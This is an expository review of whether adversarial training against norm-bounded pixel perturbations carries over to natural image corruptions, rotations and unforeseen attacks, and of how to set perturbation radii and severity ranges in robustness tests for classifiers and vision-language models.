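Most natural transformations move an input outside the norm ball, so experiments are needed to show whether robustness to one family carries over to the other. In most of these experiments, researchers adversarially train a network against norm-bounded distortions and measure its accuracy under noise, blur, fog or rotation.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

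The best argument for a link comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a picture lies at an l2 distance d from a flat boundary, beyond which the network's answer is wrong. A tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, since the rest moves it parallel to the boundary. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. The picture crosses when this number exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

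μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is only about 0.23 from the original picture. The noisy copies are much further away, because noise across n colour values has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy for the small picture, and 167 times closer for the large one. For a flat boundary to lie beyond the usual l2 radius of 0.5, the error rate in this noise would have to fall below three in ten million.

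Boundaries can curve, so a network can misclassify noisy copies of a picture without having an error close to the original. If a network failed only outside a sphere of radius 5.7 around a CIFAR-10 picture, it would also get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues therefore found the amount of noise that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the results were close to those expected for a flat boundary.

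In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of about 0.25 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack seeking that label found one at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so applying the formula to one wrong class can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

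The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies, not the original. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network therefore can't be robust in a ball around typical noisy pictures unless it misclassifies almost none of them.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more accurate in noise, and training on noise made them somewhat more robust to attacks. Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testers can use this measure as a quick check on a defence, because it needs no gradients and gradient masking can't distort it.

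But the derivation relies on noise that varies in every direction, and a brightness change moves the input along only one. Brightening adds the same number to every value, so it changes a linear classifier's score only through the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to zero, no amount of brightening moves the input across the boundary, even if the boundary is only 0.23 away. The argument therefore connects the norm ball with random noise, but we can conclude little from it about transformations that follow one particular path.

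### Which corruptions does adversarial training help?

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Adversarial training raised accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels, on eight of the 15 corruptions in their table and lowered it on the other seven.

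| Change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.01 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.40 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.02 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | +12.14 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | +9.40 |
| Zoom blur | 80.46% | 82.79% | +2.33 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.55% | −1.01 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.25 |
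| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.88 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.34 |

Whether the training helped overall depends on the averaging method. Mean accuracy over the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, worsened from 100 to 108. This division gives the most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. The error rate in fog rose from 10% to 27%, or 2.7 times the baseline, while the error rate under glass blur fell from 43% to 20%, or less than half the baseline.

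Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by *spatial frequency*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole picture (low frequency) to fine detail (high frequency). Random noise contains all frequencies equally, and blur mostly removes the high ones. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. Reducing the contrast, for example, subtracts a fraction of the picture's pattern of light and dark, which is mostly gradual changes.

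To test the idea, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, each with an l2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. With noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes across the image, which fog and low contrast disturb.

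Frequency alone doesn't explain every result. If it did, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should protect against fog, but when Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images carry much of their content in low frequencies.

Training on more varied images worked better than adversarial training on this benchmark. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training, raised mean accuracy to 86.1% and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark contains them.

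### Rotations and pixel distortions

Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training on an l-infinity ball gives almost no protection against rotation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain why the two kinds of robustness might even conflict. In their simplified data, one strong feature at a known position usually reveals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. Small pixel distortions can reverse all the weak correlations at once but can't erase the strong feature. A small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to another position, where the classifier can't distinguish it from the rest, but leaves the sum of the weak features almost unchanged.

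A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands pixel distortions but fails on rotations, while one that relies on the weak hints does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for this data, no classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks can be much better than guessing.

The experiments with real networks used an l-infinity radius of 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. Each accuracy figure was measured under attack on 1,000 images.

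| Training | CIFAR-10, ball | CIFAR-10, rotation | MNIST, ball | MNIST, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against the ball | 71.0% | 9% | 91.4% | 0.2% |
| Against rotation | 0.0% | 83% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

Neither kind of training protects against the other attack. Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on both, using whichever attack caused the higher loss on each picture. The resulting CIFAR-10 network withstood both attacks on 65.7% of pictures, and the MNIST network on 83.8%. Judging by the specialised networks, these figures would be at most 71.0% and 91.4% if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict. The networks trained on both therefore fall 5 to 8 points short, which is a far milder conflict than the near-total one in the theorem.

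Part of that drop in accuracy may come from the training method. The rotation attack leaves black corners, so a simple program could detect them and send those pictures to the network trained on rotations, and the rest to the network trained on the other attack. On CIFAR-10, this would match the specialised networks' average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%, but the jointly trained networks reached 72 to 73%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that this gap may point to a limitation of adversarial training.

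A network that withstands each kind of attack separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker trade one kind off against the other, so that using half the range of rotations and shifts, for example, left only half the l-infinity radius. Combining the two reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% and the MNIST network's from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining l-infinity and l1 distortions (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes) reduced a similar CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The smaller drop fits their proof that, for a linear classifier, mixing norm-bounded distortions gives an attacker no advantage over choosing the best one.

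In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) looked for the same conflict using random rotations instead of worst-case ones. They trained networks on rotations, raising the maximum angle from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30, then attacked the networks with PGD. They also trained networks against increasingly large l-infinity balls, then rotated the test pictures at random. Their main measure was the share of pictures on which the answer stayed the same, so a consistently wrong answer counted as a success.

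On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, more training on one family meant less robustness to the other. After a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, an attack with a radius of only 2/255 changed more than half its answers. Networks designed to handle rotation showed the same decline. When networks trained on shifts first and adversarially afterwards, the second stage removed the gains from the first.

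The experiments support a trade-off better than the accompanying theorem does. Kamath and colleagues conclude that, in their simplified data, a classifier with near-perfect accuracy under attack would do little better than chance on random half-turns. But no such classifier can exist in the case they discuss. It would also need near-perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures, because an attacker may leave a picture unchanged, and an inequality in their proof rules that out.

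### Attacks that the training did not include

Rotation has three parameters, and fog simulations are usually random. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) instead makes recognisable changes with many adjustable parameters and uses gradients to search their settings. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight main attacks. The snow attack adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, the elastic attack bends the picture with a separate displacement for each pixel, and the pixelation attack sets the amount of pixelation block by block. Others add wood grain, coloured polygons or striped noise, shift colours within horizontal bars, or alter the JPEG encoding.

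Each attack is a formula A(x, δ), where x is the image and δ is a list of adjustable numbers with a bounded norm. PGD searches over δ instead of the pixels. Developers are not allowed to train on these attacks. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over all eight.

| Network | Unchanged pictures | l-infinity ball, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l-infinity ball | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
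| ResNet-50, trained on l2 ball | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on l-infinity ball | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 (large), standard | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

For ResNet-50, training on a norm ball clearly improves robustness to attacks not used in training, but the gain is small compared with the differences between designs and training data. DINOv2, a large network from Meta, has the highest UA2 in the table even though it was not adversarially trained. ConvNeXt-V2's UA2 is within about three points of that of an adversarially trained relative with much higher l-infinity accuracy. A ranking by l-infinity accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to robustness against the eight attacks.

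Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity training. For the two ResNet-50 networks, l2 training's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, on which the l2 network scores 39.7% and the l-infinity network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the l2 network averages 10.2% and the l-infinity network 10.4%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), used six attacks and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and varied the training radius. Its scores compare a network's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack, which is set to 100.

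| l-infinity training radius (levels) | Score on the l-infinity ball | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a radius of 4 levels, the score on the ball and the score on the other attacks both rise. From 8 to 16 levels, the score on the ball still rises, but the score on the other attacks falls. At 32 levels, the score on the ball is slightly lower than at 16 but still higher than at 8, while the score on the other attacks is about 10 points lower than at 8. A tester who measured only the ball would miss most of this decline. Training on an l2 ball raised the score on the other attacks to 50.7, with substantial improvements for every attack except fog. Yin and colleagues found the same exception with random fog.

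Other methods helped without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes versions of the training pictures altered in simple, random ways, raised a ResNet-50's score on the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unchanged pictures.

### Adversarially trained CLIP

Robust CLIP models are variants of CLIP that have been adversarially fine-tuned, meaning trained further on attacked pictures. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including six robust CLIP variants, on what they call natural adversarial scenarios. Robust CLIP scored 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, both lower than standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer family of models from Google without adversarial fine-tuning, did best in nearly all the tests.

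These results are a reason for caution about adversarial fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about zoom or blur. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. A third test used an image generator to make new pictures from prompts such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. Neither test transforms a picture that the network had classified correctly, so there is no perturbation family to compare with the norm ball. Attaching a misleading label changes an existing scene, but it adds new content, and using that content may be appropriate for a model trained to match pictures with text.

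Jia and colleagues say the robust models have comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but also report that such models often do worse on standard benchmarks. Some of the lower scores may therefore be due to a general loss of accuracy.

Training data can also affect such comparisons. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data. The differences between the models' results on the ImageNet-C corruptions grew as severity increased. The best model, EVA02, had a failure rate below 30% even at severity level 5, while another model gained little from a larger dataset that lacked the same quality control. A fair test of adversarial training therefore has to compare networks that share their original training data.

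### Why the results disagree

The number of adjustable values in a distortion partly explains whether adversarial training helps against it. The training helps against random noise and the attacks in ImageNet-UA that have many such values, and does little against rotation, which has three. But it also helps against Gaussian blur, which has only one, presumably because blur mainly affects high frequencies. The best predictor is probably whether a transformation disturbs the same fine detail that pixel attacks exploit.

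Severity changes the size of the effect. Ford and colleagues give CIFAR-10 accuracies for each level of contrast reduction and fog:

| Severity level | Contrast, ordinary | Contrast, adversarially trained | Fog, ordinary | Fog, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.73% | 86.65% | 94.90% | 86.75% |
| 3 | 93.67% | 82.09% | 93.98% | 79.16% |
| 5 | 85.66% | 55.29% | 76.58% | 44.17% |

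In level 1 fog, the adversarially trained network is about 8 points behind, roughly its deficit on unchanged pictures, but at level 5 it is more than 30 points behind. A test with only mild fog would therefore find no special weakness. Testing only small distortions can also overstate robustness. Kang and colleagues found that an l2-trained network seemed well protected against small amounts of elastic bending but failed against large ones. The same group concludes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) that testers need a wide range of sizes to judge whether robustness carries over.

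The choice of ordinary network also matters. Averaged over all five levels, the contrast deficit is 15 points in Ford and colleagues' paper but only 5 in Yin and colleagues'. The adversarially trained network is probably the same in both papers, since its scores are almost identical on every corruption. The ordinary networks have the same design, but Ford and colleagues' scored 92.2% on contrast and Yin and colleagues' scored 82.3%.

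Adversarial training can appear to help or hurt robustness to rotation depending on whether the test uses the worst rotation or random ones. It slightly raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst rotation in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues and of Tramèr and Boneh, but Kamath and colleagues found that it reduced robustness to random rotation. An ordinary network already fails on almost every picture under the worst rotation, so its accuracy there can hardly fall further, but its accuracy under random rotation can still drop a lot. Kamath and colleagues also included rotations far beyond 30 degrees, which may explain part of the difference.

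The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise reverses on MNIST. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 78.2% in Gaussian noise, and from 81.4% to 27.5% in noise that changes scattered pixels completely. To explain this, Tramèr and Boneh examined such a network and found that its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l-infinity attack with a radius of 0.3 can't raise them above the threshold, but stronger noise can. This defence works only for pictures that are mostly pure black or white, so results from MNIST are poor evidence about photographs.

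The file format of the test images can affect whether robustness seems to carry over. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network classified 57% of the pictures correctly when their program added the noise directly, but only 10% on the published versions of the same noisy pictures, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as JPEG files. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

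## How large a distortion or transformation should a test allow?

Expanding the set of allowed perturbations can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a score means little without the radius or range used in the test. A limit that is too small leaves out harmless changes that the network should withstand, while one that is too large admits images for which the original label is no longer correct.

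### How the usual radii became conventions

Early papers had no agreed limit on the size of a distortion. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the 2014 paper that introduced adversarial examples measured distortions with the l2 norm but relied on judgment, rather than a derived limit, to decide whether they were small enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then argued that changing each pixel by less than 1/255 of its range should leave the class unchanged, because an 8-bit image can't record differences smaller than one level.

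That argument justifies only a tiny radius. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is eight times as large, and researchers use it mainly because others do. For ImageNet, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes 16/255 as the usual radius at the time and suggests that it is too large. In one attacked picture of a bobsled, the curbs beside the track vanished and faint images appeared on the white background. This can happen because a radius of 16/255 lets an attacker shift both a detail and its background by 16 levels, which is enough to erase any detail that differs from its background by up to 32 levels. RobustBench now uses 4/255 for ImageNet, which lowers that limit to 8 levels.

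Some researchers set the limit where a person would notice the change, but they disagree about where that is. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 distortion of 16/255 as barely detectable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed picture in its survey of 330 people. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, avoids the word "imperceptible". The average structural similarity of its pictures to the originals is 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

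If only the label matters, as Goodfellow argues, the radius can be larger. The 2021 paper puts the limit for CIFAR-10 at 30/255, beyond which a person would no longer recognise the class. The absolute limit is 127.5/255, because a distortion of that size can turn any picture into the same uniform grey picture, and no network can give that picture two different labels.

Testers can check how much their conclusions depend on the radius by trying a second one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a radius of 4/255 and repeats part of the work at 8/255. The networks trained at the larger radius were slightly less accurate, but the overall trends were the same.

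### When a small distortion changes the class

A network can pass a norm-ball test by keeping the same output when it should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes within the ball that alter the class a person would assign but leave the network's output the same. An ordinary attack test scores these outputs as correct because it compares every output with the original label.

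A radius small enough to exclude changes that alter what a picture shows also excludes harmless changes. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple gives an l2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch intact. Any l2 ball around the original photograph that contains the noisy version also contains the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every picture correctly, because each picture would be closer to the example of its own class than to any other.

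Researchers studied this question on MNIST, where networks can withstand much larger distortions than on photographs. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original toward that digit while staying within the distortion limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

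Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unchanged. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. Of 100 unchanged digits, they labelled 98 unanimously and the other two with over 90% agreement.

| l-infinity radius (scale from 0 to 1) | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

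Tramèr and colleagues then tried the digits on a 2019 network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had changed at this radius, the network's label matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the labellers' label only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 digits changed by hand, it matched the labellers' label 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that every picture in the ball keeps its original label, which is false at this radius.

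Networks adversarially trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on digits whose label had changed. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. On the digits whose label had changed at radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained at that radius never did. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 digits, so the trend across many training radii is better evidence than this one comparison.

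The ordinary MNIST test doesn't reveal the problem because its digits are clean and centred, with few ambiguous shapes. A network can therefore rely on features that merely correlate with a class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under distortions of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but they still matched it less well than the undefended network did.

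For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work at radii above the usual ones, where a distortion of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print and one of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the CIFAR-10 network that leads RobustBench, found that even at 8/255, people also misclassified many of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Some of the remaining errors are therefore on pictures with no clear correct answer, so 100% accuracy is not a realistic target for this test.

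### Setting a range for a transformation

The equipment can determine the range of a transformation. Arif and colleagues suggest that a camera's focal range could limit the zoom. The size of a distant object in a picture is proportional to the focal length, so a lens that goes from 24 to 72 millimetres can enlarge it by a factor of at most 3. Arif and colleagues used scale factors of 1.5, 2.6, 3.7, 4.8 and 6.0 for their road scenes, and a tester with this lens would keep only the first two. With a fixed lens, the range depends on distance instead. If a car's camera has to recognise a sign at any distance from 40 to 10 metres, the sign grows by a factor of 4 in the picture as the car approaches.

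Testers can set the range of viewing angles from the installation. If fitters mount a camera within 3 degrees of level and road signs lean by up to 5 degrees, the test should cover rotations of up to 8 degrees either way. This is much less than the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed.

For blur or contrast, the equipment may not give a clear limit. The tester can instead show people pictures with increasingly strong changes in blur or contrast. The 70% rule from the MNIST study would also work here, so the tester stops when fewer than 70% of people still give the original answer.

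Some changes remove the information that the answer depends on. For example, one row of pixels might alternate between black and white, and a second row might have the colours swapped. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbour turns both rows the same uniform grey. If the correct answer depends on which row it was, no network can get both right.

The right limit also depends on what the model is asked to do. A blur that leaves a dog recognisable can make the figures on a receipt unreadable. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 image changes for a test in which models read and reason about text in pictures. Pixelation reduced accuracy the most, by an average of 46.1% of its original value, but they left it out of the final test because even moderate pixelation made characters unrecognisable.

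### Screening tests for realism

Asking people about every combination of transformations would be slow, so Arif and colleagues tried an automatic measure, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID compares the internal values an existing network produces for the original pictures with those it produces for the changed ones. A low KID means the two collections of values are similar. TestifAI can predict KID for untested combinations the same way it predicts accuracy, and a user can exclude combinations whose KID is above a chosen limit.

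For road scenes, Arif and colleagues judged from examples that pictures with KID scores up to about 0.06 were generally valid. They show two versions of one scene, both with severity levels that add up to 10. The version with a KID of 0.044 is probably a valid test, but the one with 0.088 probably isn't. Some pictures scored below 0.06 even when their severity levels added up to 14, so a limit on total severity would have excluded some realistic tests.

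The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. Some recognisable pictures had the same KID as unrecognisable ones, and pictures with a higher KID were sometimes easier to identify than pictures with a lower one. This is unsurprising, because KID compares whole collections, so every picture in a test gets the same score even though noise that hides a small grey bird may hardly affect a large red truck. A tester can use KID to find suspicious combinations, but someone still has to look at the pictures.

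The average prediction error was near zero for road scenes, CIFAR-10 and the text task, but about 0.1 for handwritten digits and traffic signs. An error of 0.1 is larger than the range of acceptable scores for road scenes.

### Do milder-looking changes cause fewer errors?

Severity levels, such as the five in ImageNet-C, suggest that a mild change is easier for a network than a strong one. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested this in *VLM-RobustBench* with models that answer questions about pictures. They used 49 transformations in a total of 133 settings, because 42 of the transformations had three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off.

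The detailed figures here are from the March 2026 preprint, which covers 11 models from four families and gives averages over nine of them. The ICML conference version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and its abstract gives the same headline results.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about what pictures show.

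| Change | Strength | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening to a tenth of the original brightness | high | 1.6 |
| Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels | low | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | on | 10.1 |
| Upside down | on | 10.3 |
| Elastic stretching | high | 25.3 |
| Enlargement by resampling, factor of 6 | high | 30.7 |

Enlargement caused the worst loss for any of the nine models, 33.9 points. The preprint also gives an average loss of 3.99 points from darkening for the three Qwen models. This must be a mistake, because another of its tables shows that darkening turned only about 3% of their answers from right to wrong, and the loss can't be larger than that. Either figure is well below the loss from mild glass blur.

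Darkening looks drastic but keeps much of the information. Dividing every pixel value by ten still leaves 26 brightness levels and keeps the edges in place. Glass blur moves pixels to the wrong places, which removes fine detail even though the picture looks much the same. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models' design also contributes, because most of the models divide a picture into small patches, and shuffling or stretching may produce patches unlike those in their training data.

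These results show that "low" and "high" are not comparable between transformations. Within one transformation, higher strength usually does more harm. On MMBench, the average loss over the 42 transformations was roughly 0.7 points at low strength, 1.9 at medium and 4.5 at high. Glass blur was an exception, with the Qwen models losing an average of 7.0 points at low strength, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. Glass blur also shuffles pixels, but the only setting listed for it is the width of the blur. If the shuffling stayed the same, a wider blur may have smoothed out some of the speckle caused by the shuffling, so that the "low" setting was not the mildest.

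A few of the largest losses may come from the test rather than the models. The benchmark keeps the original answer after every change, even though inverting the colours can alter the correct answer to a question about colour, and mirroring can alter the answer to one about left and right. Questions about image style had the highest average loss of any MMBench category, and several of the changes, such as removing the colour, alter a picture's style. The listed settings also don't specify whether the enlarged picture is cropped to its original size. If it is, enlarging by a factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the scene in view, and the missing content could explain much of the loss.

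### How much the picture matters

A model that can answer a question from the text alone loses little when the picture gets worse. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model without pictures. They call the difference between the two accuracies *visual gain*, and divide the loss from each change by it:

relative corruption error = (accuracy on original pictures − accuracy on changed pictures) / visual gain.

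The loss in score from a distortion can be expressed as a percentage of the visual gain, with 100% meaning that the changed picture is no more useful than no picture. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with up to ten possible answers. Mild glass blur removed about 17% of the visual gain on MMBench and 45% on MMMU-Pro, although it lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and only 5.5 on MMMU-Pro.

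The ratio is unreliable when the visual gain is small. One Qwen model gained only 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro pictures, and its average relative error was −6.8%, which would suggest that the changes helped. It scored higher on the changed pictures than on the originals in 74.4% of the settings. The most likely explanation is that its score on the originals was low by chance, which would affect every comparison because they all use that score.

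To save computation, Saxena and colleagues used 20% samples of MMBench (869 questions) and MMMU-Pro (532 questions). The MMMU-Pro accuracies fit multiples of 1/324, not 1/532, so the scores seem to be based on only 324 questions. With that many questions, the standard error of one model's loss is roughly 1 to 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish most of the mild changes but doesn't cast doubt on the large differences on MMBench.

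The small samples also weaken another of the paper's results. Saxena and colleagues found reversals, where a model's loss fell as the strength rose from low to medium or from medium to high, in 30.2% of the combinations of model and transformation on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They treat these reversals as true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds, but a different sample of questions could still have given a different order. If the three losses came in random order, five of the six possible orders would contain a reversal, so many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro are probably noise.

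### Results from other recent models

Cheng and colleagues compared transformations more fairly by setting them all to the same four values of LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on 100 questions. The average loss still ranged from 2.0% of the original accuracy for frost to 46.1% for pixelation, with brightness at 5.8% and glass blur at 44.5%. LPIPS only approximates human judgement, and questions about text depend heavily on fine detail. But the result supports the *VLM-RobustBench* finding that apparent severity is a poor guide to difficulty.

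For their main test, Cheng and colleagues used 812 questions and five changes at three strengths. They divided each model's accuracy under its most damaging setting by its accuracy on the original pictures:

| Model | Original accuracy, charts and tables | Share kept, documents and scene text | Share kept, charts and tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.52% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.82% | 79.9% | 71.7% |
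| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.18% | 87.5% | 62.4% |

The charts and tables group also includes geometry diagrams. The Qwen model had the highest original accuracy on this group but lost the most. Each of these shares uses a single setting for all the questions, so they are not worst-case accuracies.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tested GLM-5.3, a large language model they had given vision. On MMMU-Pro, the pictures raised its accuracy by 21.04 points, from 41.85% to 62.89%. Moderate noise and moderate changes of brightness or saturation caused no clear loss. Noise with a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white lowered accuracy by 21.42 points, slightly more than the pictures had added, so the pictures had become useless.

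Making the pictures 12 times brighter reduced accuracy by 17.48 points. At that strength, every value above 21 becomes 255, which turns most of an ordinary photograph white. Testing the model without pictures is therefore an easy way to check a range of strengths. If a change reduces accuracy to the level the model reaches without pictures, the tester should find out whether people can still answer the questions before counting the errors against the model.
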